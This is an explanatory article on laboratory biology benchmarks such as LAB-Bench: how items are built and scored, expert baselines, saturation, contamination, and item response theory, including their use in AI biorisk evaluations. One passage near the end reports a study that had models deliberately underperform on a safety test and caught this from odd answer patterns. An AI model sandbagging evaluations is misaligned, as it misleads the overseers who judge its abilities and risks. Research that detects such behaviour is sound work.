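# Saturation, contamination and shelf-life of laboratory biology benchmarks

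## What a laboratory biology benchmark is

A laboratory biology benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare how well language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) handle the practical work of a biology laboratory. The items cover a working biologist's everyday tasks, such as finding a result deep inside a paper, reading a figure, looking up a record in a database, planning how to join two pieces of DNA, or working out why an experiment failed. The test takes place entirely on a computer and involves no bench work.

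Researchers have released a number of these benchmarks since 2024, and most have been useful only for a short time. Once the best models all score close to full marks, or models have been trained on the test material, researchers learn little from new scores.

Older science benchmarks resemble examinations. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) call GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam useful measures of scientific knowledge and reasoning, but argue that such sets mostly capture rote knowledge and miss the applied work of research. Singhal's example in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* is the gene-editing method CRISPR. A textbook can explain how it works but cannot teach a reader to find the fault when the cells die partway through the procedure. Singhal co-founded Benchling, which has its own benchmark to promote, but other makers of laboratory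 benchmarks draw the same distinction. The distinction is not sharp, because a model trained on enough published procedures may answer some practical questions from memory, and this causes much of the trouble with these tests.

### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that aims to automate scientific research, released the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, or LAB-Bench, on 16 July 2024. It has 2,457 questions in eight categories, according to the release announcement, *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024). The counts of public questions below come from the *LAB-Bench* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government library of ready-made tests.

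| Category | What the model has to do | Public questions |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Answer a narrow question from the full text of a research paper, where the abstract is not enough | 199 |
| SuppQA | Find information in a paper's supplementary files | 82 |
| FigQA | Interpret a scientific figure, often by combining several of its elements | 181 |
| TableQA | Interpret a table from a paper | 244 |
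| DbQA | Retrieve particular entries from biological databases | 520 |
| ProtocolQA | Find and correct the fault in a protocol, the written procedure for an experiment | 108 |
| SeqQA | Read and manipulate DNA and protein sequences | 600 |
| CloningScenarios | Work through a multi-step plan for molecular cloning, in which biologists join DNA fragments and have cells copy them | 33 |

The 1,967 public questions make up 80% of the benchmark. FutureHouse left the other 20% unpublished as a held-out set, so that it could check whether models had trained on the public part. SeqQA and DbQA supply more than half of the public questions. CloningScenarios is the smallest category, with each question worth three percentage points of the category's score, but FutureHouse expected the most from it. Rodriques estimated that each cloning question would take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes,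 and thought high accuracy on these questions was probably enough to make an AI system valuable as an assistant.

All the questions are multiple choice, because FutureHouse did not consider 2024 models reliable enough to grade free text. The options are the correct answer, several wrong ones and "Insufficient information", which allows a model to decline. Inspect Evals defines three figures. Coverage is the share of questions on which the model did not decline. Precision is the share of those attempted questions that it got right. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it got right, which equals coverage multiplied by precision. The DbQA results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, show why all three are needed. According to *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory on a literature-search tool, the model attempted about 25% of the questions and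 got half of those right, for an accuracy of about 13%.

Declining to answer can also make a weak model look more capable than it is. Rodriques reported that some models achieved better-than-chance precision on CloningScenarios by skipping the hard questions and guessing at the easier ones, without being able to derive any of the answers. He recommended checking multiple-choice results by grading free-text answers by hand.

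### An invented item: the PCR that yields nothing

ProtocolQA consists of error-insertion items. For each item, the writer takes a working protocol, changes one step, describes the failed result and asks what went wrong. A harmless invented example could use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA.

A PCR machine repeats a cycle of three temperatures. At about 95 °C the two strands of the DNA separate. The machine then cools the sample for the annealing step, in which short pieces of DNA called primers attach to the strands at either end of the stretch to be copied. At 72 °C an enzyme extends the primers into full copies. If the annealing step is too hot, the primers do not attach and the enzyme cannot extend them.

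Suppose the original protocol anneals at 58 °C, and its primers come loose at a little over 60 °C. The question writer changes 58 to 72 and leaves every other step alone. The writer then presents the altered protocol, says that a student followed it and got no product, adds that the same DNA sample and reagents had worked in another PCR the day before, and asks what change would fix the problem. Without the remark about the sample, damaged DNA could also explain the missing product, and the question would have two right answers. Laurent and colleagues, who give a changed incubation temperature as an example of an inserted error, told their question writers to choose errors that would cause an unambiguous negative result.

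**As multiple choice**, the item might offer four changes, followed by "Insufficient information": lower the annealing temperature to 58 °C, halve the amount of DNA, lengthen the final extension, or raise the separation step to 99 °C. Only the first option earns a point. A model that guesses among the four changes has a one-in-four chance of earning it, and a model that cannot find the fault unaided may still recognise the correct change on the list.

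**As an open-response item**, the question comes without options. The model writes its own answer, and a grader compares it with a reference answer, such as "the annealing temperature is too high; lower it to about 58 °C". The grader may be a person or a model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's answer against a reference answer or rubric. When the EMBL team turned LitQA2 into an open-response test, it gave GPT-4o the question, the reference answer, the response under review and, where one existed, the key passage from the source paper. GPT-4o then judged whether the response contained the correct answer and whether it committed to an answer at all.

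Free-text answers have their own grading problems. A model may suggest five changes and include the right one by chance, so Laurent and colleagues add an instruction to their protocol questions to name only one important error. Another model may propose longer primers that stay attached at 72 °C. This would be slower and more expensive, but it could work, and a grader that strictly follows the answer key would mark it wrong.

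**With a rubric**, a weighted list of points that a free-text answer must or must not contain, the same item can earn partial credit:

- 4 points for identifying the annealing step as the fault
- 3 points for lowering it to between 55 and 60 °C
- 2 points for explaining that the primers cannot attach at 72 °C
- 1 point for suggesting a trial at several temperatures
- minus 3 points for also recommending a change that would spoil a sound step, such as a much cooler separation step

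An answer that said only "the annealing temperature looks wrong" would receive 4 out of 10. Real rubrics are longer. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a benchmark of 750 tasks with 19,020 rubric criteria, about 25 per task.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, object to how the items are made, and none of these scoring methods resolves their objection. They doubt that errors planted in public protocols resemble the errors people really make, and point out that someone at the bench could consult the correct version. In the PCR case, the student would open the original protocol, see 58 °C and need no help. The item still tests whether a model can reason from a failed result back to its cause, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unplanned mistake.

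### Baselines, ceilings and contamination

A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do. The expert baseline is the score human specialists get on the same items under stated conditions. If 20 molecular biologists tried the PCR item and 17 found the fault, the baseline for that item would be 85%.

Test conditions can considerably change how models compare with humans. FutureHouse let its human participants use any tool except AI chat systems, while the models in its first tests had no tools at all. *EMBL AI Librarian* lists expert accuracies for LAB-Bench of 79% on ProtocolQA and 60% on CloningScenarios. The CloningScenarios figure is less reliable because participants often found the questions too laborious to be worth answering, and Rodriques conceded that it may be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. A model that scores above 60% is therefore not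 necessarily better than a biologist who makes a proper attempt.

The highest score a model can attain is also below 100% when the answer key or the grader is wrong on some items. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items like the PCR one, suppose the key names the wrong cause in four items and the grader rejects a sound answer, such as the longer primers, in two others. A faultless model would score 94%, which is this benchmark's attainable maximum. Headroom is the distance between the best model's score and that maximum, so a best score of 60% leaves 34 points. Nobody knows the exact attainable maximum of a real benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, uses the highest score any model has achieved as a stand-in.

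A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. The imaginary benchmark would be saturated if the five best models all scored between 92% and 94%. Akhtar and colleagues require scores to be both too close to tell apart and near the ceiling. Five models bunched around 60% would meet only the first condition. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a later kind of model might spread the scores out again. They also distinguish saturation from human-level performance. With an expert baseline of 79%, models at 80%, 86% and 92% would all have passed the experts, but the benchmark could still rank them if it had enough items.

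Contamination is exposure of a model to test material that raises its score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. If the original PCR protocol was in its training data, a model might recall 58 °C and flag 72 °C as a mismatch without understanding why the primers failed. The training data might also have included the finished question and its answer. A model that had memorised the answer key could even score above the attainable maximum, because it would repeat the key's mistakes.

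Saturation and contamination can each occur without the other. A clean test saturates when models become good at the work. If every strong model understands annealing, the PCR item will not separate them, even if its makers have kept it private. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined, and benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones. This is consistent with the reasoning above, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy makes no difference.

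A contaminated test can still have plenty of headroom. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the 100 imaginary items by reasoning, and 20 of the items, no easier or harder than the rest, leaked into its training data. It recalls those 20 and solves 32 of the other 80, so it scores 52%. The benchmark still has 42 points of headroom and the score doesn't look suspicious, but memory added 12 points to it.

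Saturation and contamination both shorten a benchmark's shelf-life, the time from its release until it stops giving useful information about new models. Saturation is fairly easy to see in a table of results. Contamination usually takes a separate check, because a correct answer scores the same whether the model understood the question or had already seen it in training.

### Who uses the scores

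Developers of research tools use the scores to find out whether a tool helps. FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to measure progress towards its own goal, and *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026), which announces a harder successor, gives the same reason on behalf of the company Edison Scientific. The EMBL team tested the model GPT-5.4 with and without its literature-search tool on four LAB-Bench categories. With the tool, accuracy on SeqQA rose from 52.5% to 63.8%, a gain of about 68 right answers out of 600. Accuracy on CloningScenarios rose from 42.4% to 45.5%, a gain of one right answer out of 33.

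AI companies also use some of the same questions to judge, before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro all included parts of LAB-Bench. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists an open-response version of 108 ProtocolQA questions among the six biological and chemical tests on which OpenAI based its decision to treat that model as highly capable in the field.

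For this purpose, much depends on the expert baseline. Reed and colleagues describe a score below the experts' as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. The Gemini report gave no expert scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little danger, but they find a high score highly ambiguous, partly because LAB-Bench draws on published information about ordinary biology and its makers did not design it to measure dangerous skills.

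## How quickly models caught up with the 2024 tests

When FutureHouse released LAB-Bench in July 2024, leading models scored far below human experts on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 48% of the ProtocolQA questions right, against 79% for the experts, and 28% of the CloningScenarios questions, against 60%. Sixteen months later, a general-purpose model matched the experts on ProtocolQA, and in spring 2026 another passed them on FigQA. DbQA is much further from saturation. In a July 2026 study, GPT-5.4 scored 37.5% on it, half the experts' 75%.

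### The record by category

AI companies publish a new model's test results in a document called a system card or model card. They mainly include results for ProtocolQA, SeqQA, CloningScenarios and FigQA, so few results are available for the other four LAB-Bench categories.

The scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and most of the expert baselines come from *EMBL AI Librarian* and cover the full question set. Later scores come from tests run under varying conditions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (17 November 2025) gives 79% on ProtocolQA for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. xAI used the multiple-choice format and switched off the model's safeguards. Its previous model, Grok 4, had reached 76%. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published in August 2026 under the company's new name, gives the latest ProtocolQA result, which is for free-text answers.

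The highest FigQA scores come second-hand from *Section 6*, notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model. Laurent and colleagues write that models have passed the human level on CloningScenarios, citing two November 2025 reports, one by Concordia AI and one by Anthropic.

| Category | Experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | General model first reported level with or above the experts | Latest score |
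|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 48% | Grok 4.1 Thinking, 79%, November 2025 | Grok 4.6, 79.6%, open-response, August 2026 |
| FigQA | 77% | no dated score | Claude Mythos Preview, 79.7% without tools, spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 89.0% with tools, spring 2026 |
| CloningScenarios | 60% | 28% | by November 2025, according to Laurent and colleagues | GPT-5.4, 45.5% with literature search, July 2026 |
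| SeqQA | 79% | 52% | no dated score | GPT-5.4, 63.8% with literature search, July 2026 |
| DbQA | 75% | 13% | no dated score | GPT-5.4, 37.5% without tools, July 2026 |

Later scores are sometimes lower. On CloningScenarios, GPT-5.4 did worse in 2026 than the models from the year before that Laurent and colleagues had in mind, and Grok 4.1 Thinking reached only 46% in the same month as the reports they cite. Neither xAI's model card nor Anthropic's published account of its FigQA tests gives the number of questions, so it is unclear whether the companies used only the public ones.

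Purpose-built systems may have caught up sooner than the table suggests. Laurent and colleagues mention several cases of near-saturation or superhuman performance in LAB-Bench categories. Two of the works they cite, OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o1 and a paper on training language agents for scientific tasks, date from December 2024, five months after the benchmark's release. They do not say which categories these systems' results apply to, so the table cannot include the dates.

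### Two measures of shelf-life

**Months to expert level** is the number of months from a benchmark's release to the first report of a model scoring above the expert baseline. It is easy to determine, and it matters to safety teams because they often use the expert score as a warning threshold. Its weakness is that it depends on how well the human participants did.

**Months to a tie** is the time from a test's release until the best models score near the top of the scale and too close together to rank. This measure fits the definition of saturation better, but it requires an estimate of how large a gap chance alone could produce. If two models both score about *p* on *n* questions, a gap smaller than roughly 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) could easily be due to chance. At a score of 80%, that margin is about 11 points on the 108 public ProtocolQA questions, 8 points on the 181 in FigQA and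 5 points on the 600 in SeqQA. At a score of 60%, it is about 24 points on the 33 CloningScenarios questions. Comparing two models question by question can reveal smaller differences, but companies usually publish only totals.

ProtocolQA probably no longer separates the leading models. Twenty-five months after the benchmark's release, Grok 4.6 answered 86 of the 108 open-response questions correctly (79.6%), while its predecessor, Grok 4.5, had answered 94 (87.0%). SpaceXAI presents the newer model as better at general biology, yet it scored lower, and the gap is small enough to be chance. The comparison covers only one company's models, and another company's best model might still score clearly higher.

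FigQA still distinguished between models when they passed the experts. According to *Section 6*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 89.0% with tools, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.1% under the same conditions. The 14-point gap is well outside the margin of error for 181 questions.

The best evidence for SeqQA is indirect. SpaceXAI reports a pooled score for multiple-choice questions on protocols, sequences and cloning, on which Grok 4.5 got 71.1% and Grok 4.6 got 80.7%. If the company used all 741 public questions in these three categories, 600 of them would be from SeqQA, and the expert average, weighted the same way, would be 78%, slightly below Grok 4.6's score. The gap between the two Groks is more than twice the margin of error for that many questions, so the pooled test could still rank them.

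| Category | Months to expert level | Months to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 16 (level with the experts) | about 25, judging by one company's models |
| FigQA | about 21 | not reached after 21 |
| CloningScenarios | 16 at most, against a doubtful baseline | too few questions to judge |
| SeqQA | perhaps 25, judging by a pooled score | not reached after 25, judging by a pooled score |
| DbQA | not reached after 24 | not reached after 24 |

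A tie between low scores does not count. On CloningScenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28.0% and GPT-4o, another model from 2024, scored 27.3%.

### Epoch AI's verdict in June 2025

On 13 June 2025, almost eleven months after LAB-Bench appeared, Ho and Berg published a review of biological risk testing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They examined eight companies' model cards. As far as they knew, four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about such tests, so their findings are based on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

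The three public benchmarks that came up most often were parts of LAB-Bench, parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge), and the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg called the first two largely saturated. They also found that models were rapidly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind and had clearly outscored the human experts.

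Later WMDP scores support them. Grok 4.1 got 87% on the WMDP biology questions in November 2025, compared with 61% for human experts. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 got 90.9% and 90.0% the following summer, so three successive models scored within four points of each other.

The review judged LAB-Bench saturated too early, at least if "saturated" means that a test can no longer separate the best models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54.9% on FigQA without tools or extended reasoning and 69.2% with both, still below the expert baseline of 77%. Mythos Preview then reached 79.7% without tools, 21 points above Opus 4.6 in the same setting, so the test had not reached its ceiling in June 2025. The review also left out DbQA, the category with the most room for improvement. It discusses only the ProtocolQA, SeqQA, CloningScenarios and FigQA parts of LAB-Bench.

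Part of the disagreement may be about what "saturated" means. Safety researchers sometimes call a test saturated once it can no longer rule out a danger, even if models still fail most of it. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a programming test as saturated although the model had cleared the pass mark in only 15 of 46 attempts. The company's threshold was one attempt in five, so the test could no longer support a claim that the model lacked the skill. By that definition, a LAB-Bench category is saturated as a safety test once a model outscores the experts, although it may remain useful for ranking models for another year.

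### Why one study still found models below the experts

In the EMBL study of July 2026, human experts averaged 73.2% across LAB-Bench's DbQA, CloningScenarios, SeqQA and ProtocolQA categories. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5%, or 54.6% with EMBL's literature-search tool, and GPT-4o averaged about 35% with or without the tool. Both models scored below the experts in every category. From these scores alone, LAB-Bench appears to have hardly aged, and the EMBL team concluded that substantial headroom remained.

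The choice of models partly explains this. GPT-4o was two years old, and GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's newest model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, from the same summer, compares Grok with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The EMBL team was testing whether its search tool helped a given model, so it did not need the strongest one available.

The test conditions probably matter more. Each model answered in a single call, without DNA sequence software or access to the databases that the DbQA questions are about. The search tool added at most 1,500 characters of text from published papers. The human participants had tools. A biologist with sequence software can find a cutting site in a long stretch of DNA in seconds, while a model without it has to work through the letters one by one. Laurent and colleagues say that many SeqQA tasks were hard in 2024 for this reason.

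Declined questions also lowered the models' scores. GPT-5.4 declined 15% of SeqQA questions and 26% of DbQA questions. The question sets also differed slightly, because the expert scores cover the full benchmark and the EMBL team ran the public part.

On ProtocolQA, where software helps least, GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% without the search tool, ten points below xAI's figure for Grok 4.1 from eight months earlier. With only 108 questions, that difference could be due to chance. The EMBL scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what GPT-5.4 can do unaided, but a poor one to how the best models of mid-2026 would compare with biologists when both have their usual tools.

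### The doubtful baseline for CloningScenarios

The claim that models have passed human experts is weakest for CloningScenarios. Laurent and colleagues, who make the claim, remind readers that the human results for this category have caveats. One is that participants often skipped the questions, as Rodriques reported.

Skipping questions may have lowered the experts' score. They attempted 82% of the questions and got 73% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If they had done equally well on the questions they skipped, their accuracy would have been 73%. That estimate is too high if they skipped the hardest questions, as they may have, but a model that scores 65% while attempting everything has not clearly beaten them.

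The comparison with experts is also uncertain because the test has only 33 questions, which gives a score of 60% a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Grok 4.1's 46% is therefore not clearly below the experts' score, nor would 70% be clearly above it.

xAI raises a broader objection, which applies to every category. It considers that published human baselines probably underestimate experts with long experience of the particular subject in question. A specialist who assembles DNA every week would probably do better on a cloning question than a biologist from another field, and the average hides that difference.

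### What drove the rise

Scores rose for several reasons at once, and companies rarely change only one thing between tests. A few comparisons do isolate a single cause.

The clearest factor is search tools. The EMBL team tested GPT-5.4 on its 91-question open-response version of LitQA2, the category on research papers. The model got 17.6% right from memory alone, 70.3% with ordinary web search, and 78.9% with EMBL's own tool. The model was the same each time, so the gain of more than 50 points came from access to the literature. On the four other categories the team tested, EMBL's tool added about four points on average, so search cannot explain most of the rise there.

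A less obvious cause is that newer models tend to decline fewer questions. GPT-4o attempted 19 of the 33 cloning questions and got 9 right. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.4 attempted 30 and got 14 right. Accuracy rose from 27% to 42%, although both models were right on about 47% of the questions they attempted. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether GPT-5.4 could answer harder questions or just guessed more often.

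On ProtocolQA, GPT-5.4 was better at picking out the right correction, whatever the reason. The two models attempted almost the same share of questions, about 95%, but precision rose from 55% to 74%. Precision also rose on SeqQA, from 50% to 62%.

**Better image reading** accounts for much of the rise on FigQA. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 79% on ProtocolQA but only 34% on FigQA, so its ability to reason at length about text did not carry over to figures. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, scored 20 points higher on FigQA in the same month. Mythos Preview then scored 21 points higher than Opus 4.6, both without tools, which also suggests that the model itself improved.

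In Anthropic's tests, an image-cropping tool and a large reasoning budget together also raised Opus 4.5's score by 14 points and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 11. Anthropic reported scores only with both aids or with neither, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Changes in grading and tools complicate comparisons between cards. For the Mythos Preview tests, Anthropic replaced its model grader, which had failed on some answers because of their formatting, and expanded the tools to include a full programming environment. It retested its earlier models in the new set-up, so scores within that card are comparable with each other but not with those in the Opus 4.5 card. Reported scores for a single model also vary a little. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, longform.social's summary of a different Anthropic card, lists 74.0% on FigQA for Opus 4.6, about a point below the 75.1%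 in the notes on Mythos Preview.

**Leakage** is the hardest cause to measure from scores alone. Any model trained since July 2024 could have had the public LAB-Bench questions in its training data. But if models had memorised most of the answers, DbQA scores should have risen along with the rest, because its questions have been public for just as long, and GPT-5.4 should have scored higher than 17.6% on LitQA2 without search. Both results are evidence against large-scale memorisation in GPT-5.4, but they do not rule out that it memorised some answers, or that other companies' models did.

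They also do not rule out that a model remembers the original protocol behind a ProtocolQA question, rather than the question itself. DbQA can't be used to check this, because a protocol that many laboratories have copied and adapted is much easier to memorise than a single database entry.

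## What a score near the ceiling can still tell

As scores rise, mistakes in the answer key make it harder to tell good models apart, and more items become easy enough for every strong model to pass. A few hard items may still separate the models long after the average score has almost stopped changing.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a multiple-choice benchmark has 100 items and the answer key is wrong on five of them, so a model that answers every item correctly scores 95%. One model is actually right on 97% of the items and another on 99%. If their mistakes are spread evenly across the items and never match a wrong key, they score about 92% (0.97 × 95) and 94% (0.99 × 95).

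By the formula used above for ties, two scores near 93% on 100 items must differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Confirming the real gap of 2 points from the totals alone would take about 1,400 items, or about 380 with a perfect answer key. Comparing the models item by item does not make 100 items enough. If the better model gets everything the weaker one gets plus two more, those two items are the only evidence of a difference, and when two equally good models differ on two items, both items favor the same model half the time.

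The better model's failures are also misleading. The model loses points on about six items, but on five of those the answer key is wrong. A developer who studied the failures to learn what the model still can't do would mostly find errors in the key.

Some widely used biology tests seem to have reached this state. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each. Scores levelled off well below 100% on three of them: PubMedQA, a set of questions about the findings of medical papers, and the biology parts of WMDP and of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination. Justen interprets the plateaus as signs of saturation and of errors in the data. A plateau alone can't prove that the answer key is wrong, because the questions the models miss might simply be hard, or the models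 might share a gap in their knowledge.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual check of part of MMLU and estimates that 6.5% of all its questions contain an error. About 57% of the virology questions checked had a fault, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key, so a faultless model could score no more than about 70% on them. Some of the errors are obvious. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes an MMLU ecology question that asks for a living factor affecting a population. The answer marked correct is a change in the atmosphere, although another option concerns the animals' food supply.

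An estimate of the error rate can also show that a test is *not* saturated. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, which would be near the ceiling only if about half the test were unanswerable. They considered that implausible because the questions had gone through extensive review.

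### How much information an item carries

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for human examinations, puts a number on what each item contributes. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a particular language model answers a particular item correctly:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

- *P* is the probability of a correct answer.
- *θ* (theta) is the model's ability.
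- *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. When *θ* equals *b*, the model has a 50% chance.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.
- exp is the exponential function.

If the PCR item from the first section has an *a* of 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty finds the fault half the time. A model one unit more able finds it 73% of the time, and a model three units more able, 95%. If *a* were 2, the model one unit above would succeed 88% of the time. Researchers estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties and *a* values together from a large table of which models got which items right. The zero point and unit of the ability scale are arbitrary, so researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

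The information an item gives about a model's ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). With *a* = 1, an item carries 0.25 units if the model gets it right half the time, and 0.0475, about a fifth as much, if the model gets it right 95% of the time. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table applies this to tests of identical items with *a* = 1.

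| Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Standard error with 100 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

A small rise in score near the ceiling can still reflect a large improvement. On this scale, a model must gain 1.4 units of ability to go from 50% to 80%, and 1.7 units to go from 95% to 99%. The second gain is larger but raises the score by only four points, which a benchmark of ordinary size can barely detect.

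Real items also differ greatly in discrimination (*a*). Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using the answers of 192 language models. Within each benchmark, *a* varied roughly tenfold. Because the formula squares *a*, the most discriminating items can provide about a hundred times as much information as the least discriminating, when each is taken at the ability level where it is most informative.

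### Finding the bad keys

The two-parameter curve assumes that a sufficiently able model will always get the item right. But if the answer key is wrong, the strongest models are the most likely to lose the point. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this pattern to search for errors. They add a floor to the curve for lucky guesses and a ceiling for the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. They fit the curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling at 100% and once with it at zero. If the second fit is better, stronger models match the key less often, and the item is worth checking by hand.

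They tried this on seven benchmarks with 20,986 items and 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, was right about 91.5% of its top 200, so the makers of a small biology benchmark could do most of this checking with a spreadsheet.

The 95% figure needs some caution. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh the judgements of several strong models to decide which answer keys were wrong, instead of having people label every item. If strong models make the same error, the search will flag a correct key and the check will confirm the mistake. Land and Bikel did not trust this check for GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and assumed that its keys were correct. Specialised laboratory questions present the same difficulty, so a biologist would have to look at each flagged item.

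### The RAND study

In August 2026, the research organisation RAND applied item response theory to dual-use biology, knowledge that can serve both medicine and people who want to cause harm. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmark data to try to identify what AI can do now that it could not do before. It combines the statistical model with a classification of the tasks to help interpret the results.

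They found that many of the tasks are no longer informative. Some frontier tasks still distinguish between models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

Some of that concentration is unavoidable, since models can't improve on tasks they already pass. It matters more which hard tasks they have started to pass, and an average score would barely show this. Suppose every recent model passes the easy 80% of a test's items, and success on the other 20% triples from one item in five to three in five. The overall score rises from 84% to 92%, which looks like the last few points of a saturated test. The tasks' relevance to risk is still a theory, so a gain on them is not a measured increase in danger.

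### When easy items can go

Removing uninformative items can reveal a difference between models. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, of which 160 are easy for every current model, 10 have wrong answer keys, and 30 still separate models. Model A gets 14 of those 30 right and model B gets 23. They score 87% and 91.5% on the whole test, a gap that chance could explain, but 47% and 77% on the 30 items that separate models, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

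This is legitimate only if the 30 items were chosen without looking at A and B. If a company picked the items its new model had just learned to solve, the progress it reported would reflect its choice of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid this by choosing items using the answers of 75% of their models and testing the short version on the other 25%. On several benchmarks, about ten items picked to suit each model were enough to recover its score on the full benchmark. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, similarly found that 10% of the questions in 16 benchmarks gave nearly the same picture of which models were stronger. It also found that a plain average was slightly better than its own method at predicting how models would rank on randomly chosen new items.

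Scores on a shortened test can't be compared directly with scores on the original. The expert baseline on ProtocolQA, for example, applies to the full set of questions. If the easy ones are removed, the experts' score has to be recalculated on those that remain, or a model will wrongly seem to have fallen behind the experts. A laboratory that wants to know whether an assistant can handle routine work should keep the routine questions, because it needs to know how often the assistant fails on them, even if that rate no longer helps rank models.

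Easy items can also expose a model that is deliberately underperforming. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with maximum caution on certain parts of a safety test, then looked for answer patterns that didn't fit the model's overall ability, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. They caught at least 80% of these cases, using a threshold that would also flag one in ten models that were not underperforming on purpose.

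Items that every model passes and items that every model fails are both useless for ranking today's models, but the failed items may be all the headroom the benchmark has left. They may also have wrong answer keys, so someone has to check them before discarding them.

### Few models, shared mistakes

Item response theory developed around examinations taken by thousands of people. A biology benchmark may have results from only 20 or 30 models, and the estimates can then be badly wrong. If all the models above some ability level happen to pass an item and all those below it fail, the best-fitting value of *a* is infinite. With few models such splits are common, and the items that appear most informative may appear so only by chance.

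Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting nearly 200 models into two halves and fitting each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items that seemed to discriminate best in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. On another benchmark, the figure was 38%. When they added a mild assumption that extreme values are unlikely, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

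Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six well-known benchmarks. Traditional estimation methods sometimes failed to handle the large number of items. Faster methods handled them, but gave unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed, for instance when they were clustered.

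Language models are also less independent of each other than people taking an exam. If 12 of 30 models are versions of the same system and all make the same error about a reagent, the analysis counts that one error as 12 separate failures. The item will look harder than it is, and if those models score well overall, the item's correct answer key may look wrong. Land and Bikel reduced this risk by excluding models whose right and wrong answers matched another model's too closely. Few biology benchmarks have enough published results to allow this.

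The basic model also gives each language model a single ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that when a test mixes several skills, a sound item may look inconsistent with the rest because it measures something else. LAB-Bench as a whole would be a poor candidate for a single scale, because Grok 4.1 did far better on protocols than on figures. A benchmark may also measure something more general than its name suggests. Ai2 found that WMDP results across 100 models mostly followed general reasoning ability, so a rise in WMDP scores may reflect little more than better reasoning.

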